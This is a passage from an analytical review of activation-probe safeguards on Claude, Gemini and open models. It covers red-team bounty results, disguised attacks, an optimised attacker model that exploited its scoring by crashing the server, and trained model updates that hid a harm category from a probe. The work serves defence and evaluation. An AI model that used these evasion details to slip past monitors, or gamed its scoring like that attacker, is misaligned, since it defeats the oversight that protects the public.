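Training then reduces the loss, which is the weighted average of the errors at all positions. The constant τ sets how strongly the weighting favours high scores, and the researchers used τ = 1.

A harmful answer might have smoothed scores of −4, −4, 0 and 3 at four successive positions. The last position gets 95% of the weight and the first two get less than 0.1% each. With equal weights, the loss would be about 2.2, nearly all of it from the first two positions, where the text was still harmless. The weighted loss is under 0.1, so training does little to raise the early scores.

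In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the position that looks most harmful, which is the one most likely to cause a false alarm. This suits streaming, where one flag cuts off the rest of the answer. The probe let through the most attacks with neither smoothing nor weighting, fewer with either one, and the fewest with both.

The labels came from a text classifier, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that the researchers fine-tuned to estimate how likely each exchange was to be harmful. They trained the probe to reproduce those estimates from activations, though the original yes-or-no labels worked about equally well. This procedure establishes a correlation, in the sense used earlier, and doesn't require anyone to know what the probe's weights respond to.

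### Why the probe and the text classifier work better together

The researchers compared the probe with two text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people who had not contributed to the training data tried to extract information about weapons. They set the thresholds so that every filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which the researchers had built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

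However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. Two filters calibrated to the same refusal rate on general conversation from WildChat can still refuse a biologist's legitimate requests at very different rates.

Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's gave better protection than either alone. It also worked better than combining the two text classifiers, which takes more compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to measure the result. This slightly inflates every combination's result, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

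*Constitutional Classifiers++* explains this by comparing how the filters ranked the attacks from least to most harmful. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. All three were trained on the same kind of examples, so the data alone can't account for the difference. A likely reason is that a disguise that misleads one text classifier will often mislead the other, while the probe can draw on Claude's interpretation of the request.

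That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. The probe also differs from the text classifiers in being a simple weighted sum on top of a larger model, and this alone could lead to different mistakes. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that attackers will find internal representations much harder to manipulate than outputs, but a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand cannot test that.

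The comparison also covers only attacks. It shows that the probe and the text classifier tend to miss different harmful exchanges, but it doesn't show whether they raise false alarms on different harmless ones. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of detectors for regulatory compliance, gives some reason to doubt that they do. It concludes that scores based on activations track a broad impression of risk, not whether a text breaks a particular rule in its context. It also finds that probes share blind spots with text-based guard models, and cites a concurrent study with the same finding for harmful content. If Anthropic's probe behaves similarly, its extra flags on benign science would make sense, since legitimate virology can sound dangerous. The text classifier might then make some of the same mistakes.

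In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the Haiku classifier, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

So the probe still has slightly more influence than the text classifier once an exchange reaches the second stage. Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives a virology question a score of 4, the classifier has to score it below about −4.9 for the answer to go through.

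### Less compute, but not the fewest refusals

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the four versions as follows. The first row is Anthropic's own new implementation of the older design.

| Version of the filter | Compute, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
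| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it saves compute. The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction, but that is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The fairest measure of the probe's contribution is the eightfold reduction from the previous version, the text cascade. Two changes roughly account for this reduction. Replacing the small text classifier with a probe removes 77% of the cascade's compute, and the share of traffic that goes to the second stage fell from about 10% to 5.5%. If the second stage uses as much compute per exchange as before, the new total is 27.8% × 0.23 × 0.55, or 3.5%. Anthropic estimates that the filter would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude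 Opus 4.0.

How far refusals have fallen depends on which of two figures is used for the older design. Anthropic says they have fallen by 87%, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05% now. The table gives 0.073% for a reimplemented version of the older design on production traffic, which makes the fall about a third.

The two versions in between refused even less. Moving from the text cascade to the probe raised refusals from about 360 to 500 per million queries. The rates come from different periods, so some of the increase may reflect changes in what people asked. They also aren't strictly false positive rates, since some of the refused queries were presumably harmful. But they are not evidence that adding a probe made the filter more accurate on ordinary traffic.

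The figure for the probe comes from December 2025, when Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring live traffic without acting on the results. Out of every million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, which would clear more than 99% of them, so the probe can raise many more false alarms than a filter that refuses on its own.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

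Anthropic tests its filters by paying outsiders to break them, which is called red-teaming. The top reward in these campaigns was between $25,000 and $35,000. Participants received eight forbidden questions and looked for a single strategy that would get Claude to answer them all. A language model graded each answer against a list of points an unguarded model had covered. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got at least half the unguarded model's score on more than five of the eight questions.

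Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe-based system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Attackers had found five in the text cascade in about 569,000 attempts. Anthropic describes the new system as its most robust yet, and the table shows 42% fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt than for the text cascade.

Such small counts can't support much of a comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the probe-based system runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. The text cascade's interval, about 0.003 to 0.021, lies entirely inside it. If the two systems were equally easy to break and the six vulnerabilities had fallen at random among the 767,000 attempts, the chance of the probe-based system having one or none would be slightly more than half.

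Even the comparison with the oldest design is uncertain. At that design's measured rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding no more than one is about 12%. The real uncertainty is greater, because this calculation assumes that the old rate is known exactly and that attempts are independent. The rate is only an estimate, and each attacker learns from earlier failures.

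The test conditions also differed. The systems protected different Claude models, and a model that is better at refusing dangerous requests leaves less for its filter to catch. Before testing the text cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably helped attackers, so they may make the two later systems look weaker than they are compared with the earlier ones.

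The time taken to find vulnerabilities doesn't show which system is harder to break either. The only success against the probe-based system took 30 hours, longer than the fastest success against any other version. But because there was only one, 30 hours is also the average, which is shorter than the text cascade's average of 33 hours.

No participant found a universal jailbreak, one that worked on all eight questions, for the probe-based system. The attack that succeeded must have worked on six or seven. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the text cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The published results for the probe-based system come from the same kind of bounty programme, so they are little guide to how it would fare against those experts. They do suggest that the new filter is probably not much easier to break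 than the old cascade, while using an eighth of the compute.

Some failures have nothing to do with how well a classifier reads text or activations. During development, Anthropic's engineers found that ordinary infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a larger gap, which no test of the classifiers' accuracy would have revealed. One of Anthropic's risk reports had disclosed that its weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026.

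### Probes in Anthropic's later safeguards

In 2026 Anthropic extended the design to cyber misuse. Probes monitored three categories of use of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 3*, a third party's summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card (the developer's published report on its testing and safeguards). At that stage Anthropic also restricted the model to vetted partners.

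By June, Anthropic was relying on the filter to release a similar model to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one model released in two forms. Mythos 5 went to selected partners, while Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards. For cyber misuse, a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a text classifier. The results from both determine whether a conversation is blocked. Engineers trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks that worried them most, and attacks generated by automated systems. They gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out in many steps, because they thought these were the most likely route to widespread abuse. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer.

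Anthropic reports one direct measurement of these safeguards. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Nobody in the benchmark tries to hide their purpose, so this shows good coverage only of undisguised attacks. The flag came after 27 turns on average, out of a possible 300, so the more capable model had often done some work before the safeguards flagged it. The result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how well a text cascade without a probe would have done.

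The cyber filter seems to interrupt users much more often than the weapons filter did in the December trial, although the published figures are not directly comparable. The newsletter Natural20 cites Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 falls back to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers cyber misuse, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, and a session can contain many queries. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions triggered the fallback. Blocking harmless requests is hard to avoid in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. Anthropic says it trained the classifiers to sort requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, instead of blocking the whole subject.

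The September successor, Claude Fable 5.1, has the same two stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model describes the probe as escalating whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity, whereas the June card used the word "suspicious". If the new wording reflects a change in the design, the first stage now works more like a topic detector. *Constitutional Classifiers++* contrasted its own probe, which looked for jailbreak attempts, with a topic filter that OpenAI used as a first stage. Detecting the topic should let fewer attacks get past the first stage but send more legitimate work to the second.

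According to Anthropic, the new filter caught every harmful cyber request in its test. It also blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's filter, though still more than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable. Users may now ask Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need the help.

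To check how the filter handles searches for vulnerabilities, Anthropic used its monitoring probes to sample real traffic and had a language model grade the samples. This is a practical way to find rare cases in mostly ordinary traffic. It is worse at finding conversations that the probes miss, because those may never enter the sample.

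## Google DeepMind's probes for cyber-attack requests to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect cyber-attack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in public versions of Gemini. These probes score only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's weapons filter also scores the answer as Claude writes it. The main difficulty was that a probe that works on a short question can fail almost completely when the same question appears inside a large body of code, and Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

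### Harmful requests that look like security work

Attackers and defenders often ask for the same things, so the study needed harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. Security specialists collected these prompts, called "hard negatives" in the study. Ordinary programming questions, which are even more common, also look somewhat like attacks.

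The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short: 1,928 attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They deliberately made the validation and test data different from the training data. The ordinary prompts for training came from one Google product. Those for validation and testing came from another, with non-coding prompts used for validation and coding prompts for testing. The researchers set each probe's threshold using only short attacks and short ordinary prompts.

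The researchers also tested the probes on kinds of input absent from their training data. To make long prompts, they surrounded a short request with open-source code until the prompt was close to Gemini's length limit. In the harmful versions, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Other test prompts used known jailbreaks or disguised an attack as part of a story. The model stayed the same throughout, so the test measures only the effect of changing the inputs, not of updating the model, which can also break a probe.

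Kramár and colleagues combine the results into one weighted error. Their published totals fit this formula:

error = (50 × F + 2 × H + 5 × M) / 57

F is the average false positive rate on short and long ordinary traffic, H is the average false positive rate on hard negatives, and M is the average share of attacks missed across five test sets. The researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier. Its F is 0.5%, its H is 16.9% and its M is 11.5%, which gives an error of 2.04%.

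The weights reflect a judgement that flagging ordinary users is much worse than missing an attack, and that flagging an occasional security question is acceptable. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic raises the weighted error as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. A detector can therefore have a weighted error below 3% and still miss nearly half of the attacks in one of the five sets.

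### Why averages fail on long prompts

The simplest probe averages its token scores. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score +4 each, and the harmless tokens around them score −1 each. With 50 harmless tokens, the average is (200 − 50) / 100 = 1.5, and a probe with a threshold of zero flags the prompt. With 99,950 harmless tokens, the average is (200 − 99,950) / 100,000, or about −1, so the probe misses the same request.

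The averaged linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 231 long attacks, in which case the probe caught two.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem, because the maximum is +4 however much code surrounds the request. But a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores high by chance. If one harmless token in a million does, a 100-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a chance of about 59%.

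The moving-average probe from Cunningham and colleagues, which keeps the highest running average, is a compromise between the two. In the Gemini study, the formula for that average was:

running average = 0.5 × new token's score + 0.5 × previous running average

This probe halves the weight of each earlier token at every step, so only the last few tokens matter much. It missed 1.73% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts and 75.41% of harmless security conversations. Its weighted error was higher than that of plain averaging.

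### Attention, MultiMax and rolling windows

The more elaborate designs begin by passing each token's activations through a small neural network, which turns them into a shorter list of numbers, y. An attention probe then computes a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens themselves. It has several "heads", each with two learned lists of numbers. One list, q, determines how much a token counts, and the other, v, determines how harmful it looks. For head h and tokens j, the formula is:

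score = sum over h of [ sum over j of exp(q_h · y_j) × (v_h · y_j) / sum over j of exp(q_h · y_j) ]

Unequal weights help, but a long enough prompt can still overwhelm them. If one head gives each of the 50 harmful tokens in the earlier example 150 times the weight of a harmless token, the score is about 4 in the short prompt. Among 99,950 harmless tokens it falls to about −0.65, and the probe misses the attack. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged no ordinary long prompts but missed 87.88% of the long attacks. This contradicts their description of the trouble with attention probes on long prompts as too many false alarms.

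Their first remedy, MultiMax, drops the weights and keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head:

score = sum over h of [ maximum over j of (v_h · y_j) ]

This brings back the accidental peaks. A MultiMax probe missed 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.76% of ordinary long prompts. With 20 heads, any of which can produce an accidental peak, it flagged 82.14% of those prompts.

The design that the researchers selected for further work searches for a harmful passage instead of a single harmful token. It takes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. If a_j is the attention weight of token j and v_j is its harm score, then for one head:

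score = maximum over t of [ sum of a_j × v_j / sum of a_j ], where j runs from t − 9 to t

A window inside the 50 harmful tokens scores 4 however long the prompt is. Averaging over the window also makes a single stray token less likely to trigger an alarm, as Anthropic's 16-token training window does.

These probes need little computation to update as each token arrives. An attention probe can store two numbers per head, the current average and the total weight so far, and update both instead of recomputing the weights for the whole text. A rolling-window probe needs to store only the last few tokens and the best window so far.

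### Results against prompted Gemini models

The researchers compared the probes with three Gemini models that read both the prompt text and instructions for detecting cyber misuse. The table gives the main results. "Rewritten attacks" are the attacks disguised as stories.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
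|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Moving-average linear probe | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 44.78% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
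| Rolling-window probe, MultiMax scoring | 0.5% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 1.73% | 22.97% | 2.50% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The selected probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks, although it was trained only on short text. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better overall, but its training cost 22 times as much because the activations for million-token prompts don't fit in the training chips' memory. The window is therefore mainly a way to avoid collecting and processing long training prompts, which saves a considerable amount when researchers want to try many designs.

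AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions, generated about 2,500 probe designs. It independently produced a design similar to MultiMax, and its best design had a weighted error of 2.53%. However, the scores that guided the search included results on some long prompts, so the best design's result is weaker evidence that a probe can generalise from short text to long.

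Kramár and colleagues wrote in the February 2026 version of their paper that the rolling-window probe with MultiMax scoring outperforms all the language models, and the sentence was still there in August. But in their own table, the probe beats only Flash-Lite. Its error is 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro.

The selected probe beat Flash on long attacks and on hard negatives. It flagged 6.71% of short harmless security questions, compared with Flash's 14.09%. (Anthropic's probe, by contrast, flagged more harmless science content than a text classifier did.) Flash was better on ordinary traffic, rewritten attacks and attacks that develop over several turns. The probe missed 26.25% of these multi-turn attacks, and Flash missed 13.51%.

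The ranking also depends on the weights, and the probes look best when false alarms matter most. In earlier work on the paper, the researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. On that measure the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. They raised the weight to 5 because a weight of 1 led to very high miss rates, with the selected probe missing about 70% of rewritten attacks. A company can adjust a probe's threshold to suit the weights it chooses, whereas the prompted models only answered yes or no.

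Two of the comparisons may be unfair, one to the language models and the other to the linear probes. The language models were given only instructions. Eight other sets of instructions brought no clear improvement, but a text classifier trained on the same examples might have done better. When the researchers tested their designs on public datasets with the open model Gemma 2 9B, their own linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, while logistic regression from earlier work reached about 0.95. They attribute the difference to training software that they had tuned for much larger probes. Averaging over a long enough prompt would make any linear probe fail, but a better-trained one might have narrowed the gap on short text.

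### Attacks adapted to the filter

The researchers disguised attacks in two ways. First, they applied publicly known jailbreaks to short attacks, for example by adding a string of characters that tends to make a model comply. The selected probe missed 2.41% of these, while Flash missed 8.74% and the averaged linear probe missed 70.48%. Second, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as a natural part of a story. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these, about twice the share that Flash missed.

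This may be because adding characters leaves the harmful passage intact, so a ten-token window can still detect it, while a story can spread the same request over many sentences. The results don't test this explanation, but they do show that a design that copes with a change in length can still fail when the wording changes.

Rewriting a prompt can also make it harmless, in which case letting it through is correct. Another model therefore checked Gemini's answer, and an attack counted as successful only if that answer was at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

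The researchers expected persistent attackers to do better, so they gave an attacking model up to ten turns and told it after each one whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. This feedback didn't help. Ten independent first attempts succeeded more often than ten attempts that built on one another, so the final test used a single rewrite. AlphaEvolve then improved the attacker's instructions, raising its success rate from 20% to 26%. (Some early runs had found a shortcut, writing prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing answer as a success.)

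A 26% success rate per attempt is still worrying because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent and every request equally easy to disguise, ten attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Requests differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but human attackers may learn from feedback better than this model did. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

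### Sending uncertain prompts to Flash

The selected probe raises too many false alarms to be the sole basis for refusing requests. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the error rates for short prompts hold, then in a million requests the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag at least 7,000 harmless ones. Even Flash would wrongly flag about 2,500.

The researchers therefore combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds. With thresholds of −2 and 3, for example, the system would pass any prompt scoring below −2, flag any scoring above 3 and send the rest to Flash for a decision. Anthropic's cascade instead sends everything above a single threshold to its second stage.

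To find good thresholds, the researchers first sent every prompt to Flash. They then returned prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, each time choosing the end that added less error per Flash call avoided. Error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash, according to the paper's main figure, though the appendix gives about 3% in places. Sending more increased the error, so the probe must have had a lower weighted error than Flash on prompts with extreme scores. A cascade using about a fiftieth of Flash's compute had a lower error than Flash alone.

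The saving in compute is well supported, since running the probe takes less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. The gain in accuracy is much less certain. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the error bars overlap, and the bars don't all measure the same thing. For a probe, they show how the result might vary if the researchers trained another 100 copies and kept the one that did best on the validation data, as they did for every design. For Flash, they show how the result might vary with a different test set of the same size, which the probe's bars don't account for. The researchers also used the test results to choose the best operating points, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

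On the 812 ordinary long prompts, the selected probe raised ten false alarms and Flash raised six. Because ordinary traffic is weighted so heavily, this difference of only four prompts accounts for more than a third of the gap between the two detectors' errors.

It is equally unclear which of the top probes is best. Across repeated resamples of the training runs, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's best design only 51% of the time. It beat the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time, so the evidence that the new designs outperform the older ones is much stronger.

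### Probes on open models

An independent study, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), used probes to look for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice, whether or not they involved misuse. The researchers trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets that included medical records, mental health posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

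The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a millionth of the compute. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

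All the detectors probably did better on this data than they would in a public service. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test conversations, and people who checked samples largely agreed with its labels. But the researchers removed the conversations it labelled ambiguous, which a public service can't do. High-stakes cases also made up half of each test set.

The probe designs that did best in McKenzie and colleagues' tests differed from those that did best on Gemini. Attention probes and simple averages both beat the highest rolling average, the design that Kramár and colleagues later adapted for their Gemini probes. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, so a method that keeps only the most alarming passage loses context. When a request for malware sits in a million tokens of code, however, nearly all the context is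 irrelevant. No single way of pooling tokens is therefore likely to suit every guardrail.

Hand-written examples showed how the attention probe could go wrong. It flagged a question about leaving through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It did not flag praise for "responsible money laundering". In a prompt about a jammer, the word "jammer" scored high, but the probe gave more weight to reassuring words such as "research" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. Asking for a holiday itinerary before asking how to harass people also lowered the score, so harmless text can dilute a harmful request even in a short prompt.

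Cascades also helped here. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with middling probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores. Even a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model, which alone did worse than the probe, improved the result, which suggests that the probe and the model made different mistakes. With stronger models, the cascade often matched the accuracy of the model alone while using a half to a third of the compute. The cascade never beat the best detector, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B that read every conversation.

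Extra training partly made up for the difference between the training data and real use. Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the target dataset improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers didn't give the language models the same extra training, so this comparison doesn't show that probes adapt better than language models.

Another way to improve a probe is to make its formula more expressive. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, started with a linear probe on the averaged activations, z, and added terms of higher degree:

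score = b + w · z + sum over k from 2 to 5 of [ sum over r of λ_kr × (u_kr · z)^k ]

Training sets the values of λ and u. The squared terms multiply activations in pairs, so the score can depend on two of them being high at once. Training adds one degree at a time and freezes the earlier terms, so the probe can stop after any of them. It goes past the linear part only when a case is still uncertain. This cascade inside a single probe came close to the full formula's accuracy with little more computation than a linear probe needs.

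The gains over a linear probe were small. Oldfield and colleagues tested both methods on WildGuardMix, a public collection with many deliberately deceptive prompts. They measured F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught and equals 100 for a perfect detector. On the open model Gemma 3 27B, the linear probe scored 88.03 and the full formula 88.86. On three other models, the improvement ranged from 0.04 to 1.35 points. Since the method averages activations over the whole prompt, it should also have trouble with long text, as the linear probe does.

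With the extra terms, researchers can calculate how much each pair of activations adds to a score. For a request to build a nuclear bomb, the linear and squared terms gave a score of 18.11, while the two pairs that Oldfield and colleagues highlight as raising the score added only 0.005 each. The calculation is exact but hardly explains why the probe flagged the prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that such combinations are hard for people to interpret.

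Changing the data affected scores much more than changing the formula. The linear probe for Gemma 3 27B scored 97.83 on prompts held out at random from the training collection, almost ten points more than on the separate test set. The full formula's score fell by about as much, from 98.34 on the held-out prompts to 88.86 on the test set.

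## A probe left in place when the model is updated

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on one fixed version of Gemini, but companies keep replacing the models behind their products. A probe's weights fit one model's activations, and an updated model can produce different activations for the same prompt. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured what happens when a developer replaces the model but keeps the old probe and threshold, though they don't claim that any company does this.

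The researchers studied 16 updates to publicly available models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the older model, using 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then ran the same test prompts through the older and newer models. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each, for a total of 18 test cases.

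A guardrail "fails closed" if its false positive rate at least doubles, so that it flags harmless requests it used to pass. It "fails open" if the rate falls by at least half, which makes it more permissive than its developer intended.

| Phase of the study | Failed closed | Failed open | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (9 cases) | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Second (9 cases) | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Most updates in the first phase went from a base model, trained only to continue text, to a version trained to follow instructions. Most in the second went from one instruction-trained version to another. The phases also differed in how the models received the prompts, so comparing them doesn't establish that the second kind of update is safer. In the first phase, both models received the bare text, while in the second, nearly all received it in the chat format their developers had released. The result also depends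 on which activations the probe uses. When Shire and Kim used the activations at the last position instead of averaging over the user's message, and chose the layer again, no second-phase case failed closed. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 switched from failing closed to failing open.

### What a moved threshold does in use

The largest change came when Mistral-7B was updated from its base version to its instruction-trained version. The probe's false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 40% to 79%. Detection rose in all ten cases that failed closed. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, false alarms per million requests would rise from about 10,000 to 151,000, and true alarms from 40 to 79.

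After an update, a probe's accuracy can fall most on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Shire and Kim checked this with XSTest, a public test set with questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). A probe at one of the middle layers flagged 5% of the safe questions before the same Mistral update and 48% after it.

A developer would probably notice 15 times as many alarms. The one case that failed open, an update from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-trained model, would be easier to miss. The share of attacks the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, and its false positive rate fell to about a twentieth. In the same million requests, false alarms would drop from about 10,000 to 550, and the share of alarms that were real would rise from under 1% to about 6%. Someone who looked only at the alarms might think the guardrail had improved.

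### Why AUROC stays the same

The usual way to check a probe on a new model is to measure its AUROC again, but AUROC ignores the threshold.

Suppose that a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that its scores for harmful prompts follow the same distribution two units higher. The AUROC is then about 0.92. A threshold 2.33 units above the harmless average flags 1% of harmless prompts and catches 37% of harmful ones. If an update to the model raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold is only 1.03 units above the new harmless average, so the guardrail flags 15% of harmless prompts and catches 83% of harmful ones. The AUROC is still about 0.92, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and adding 1.3 to every score doesn't change their order.

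These invented figures are close to the real ones for Mistral, where the AUROC went from 0.917 to 0.911. That fall of 0.0058 was the largest change in either direction in any of the 18 cases. (It applies to the layer that Shire and Kim had selected for each probe. At other layers, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106.)

Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. If the average stays put but the spread grows by half, a 1% false positive rate becomes about 6%. Shire and Kim modelled both effects by transforming each harmless prompt's old score:

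modelled score = new average + (old score − old average) × (new spread / old spread)

The second phase tested this on 63 combinations of update and layer, with predictions registered beforehand. The formula's estimate of the change in the false positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90% of combinations, compared with 73% for a formula that shifted the scores without changing their spread. In the 22 combinations where the rate really changed, the first formula was that close in 77% and the second in 41%. The first formula can explain a change but can't forecast it, because it needs scores from the updated model.

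*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) treats a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70 after the update. None of the 18 cases meets this standard. Shire and Kim also tested the standard on 156 combinations of case and layer from the first phase, where it caught only 2% of those whose false positive rate had doubled or halved. Counting how many stored harmless prompts reached the threshold after the update caught 94% of them, with false alarms on 11% of the undamaged combinations.

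The purpose of an update may also affect how much it disrupts a probe. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral model themselves, on either general instructions or safety examples. After 100 training steps, the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.4 times its target with the general data and 10 times with the safety data. They interpret this as a sign that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the result is only suggestive, but it would be awkward if safety training tended to disrupt a model's guardrail more than other training did.

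### Re-setting the threshold

The simplest repair is to change the probe's threshold without retraining the probe. The developer runs the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold through the updated model and picks a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This requires no new labels and only one pass over about 1,000 prompts. In all nine first-phase cases, resetting the threshold brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

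Those averages cover many random splits of the data, but a developer re-sets the threshold only once. With 1,000 prompts, a 1% threshold depends on roughly the tenth-highest score, so sampling error will often put the true rate anywhere between 0.7% and 1.3%. A larger stored set would narrow that range. The prompts must also resemble the harmless traffic the guardrail receives. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which re-setting the threshold on a different population left the rate off target.

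The repair controls false alarms, but the guardrail may catch fewer attacks than before. In the worked example, the repair would restore both rates exactly because every score moved by the same amount. After the real Mistral update, the repaired guardrail caught 35% of attacks on one dataset, down from 40% before the update, and 63% on the other, down from 71%. In the remaining first-phase cases, the share caught was close to the old figure or higher. A developer needs labelled harmful prompts to find out whether the share has fallen, and harmless prompts can't show this.

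The repair also fails if someone has tampered with the stored reference set. A malicious update may go undetected even if the set is intact. Shire and Kim trained updates to hide a single category of harm from the probe. For one of three categories, three of five attempts succeeded without triggering either the AUROC check or a check on the false positive rate. A further check, using labelled harmful prompts kept for the purpose, did detect the attack, but they designed it after seeing the attacks and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

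### Where the other studies disagree

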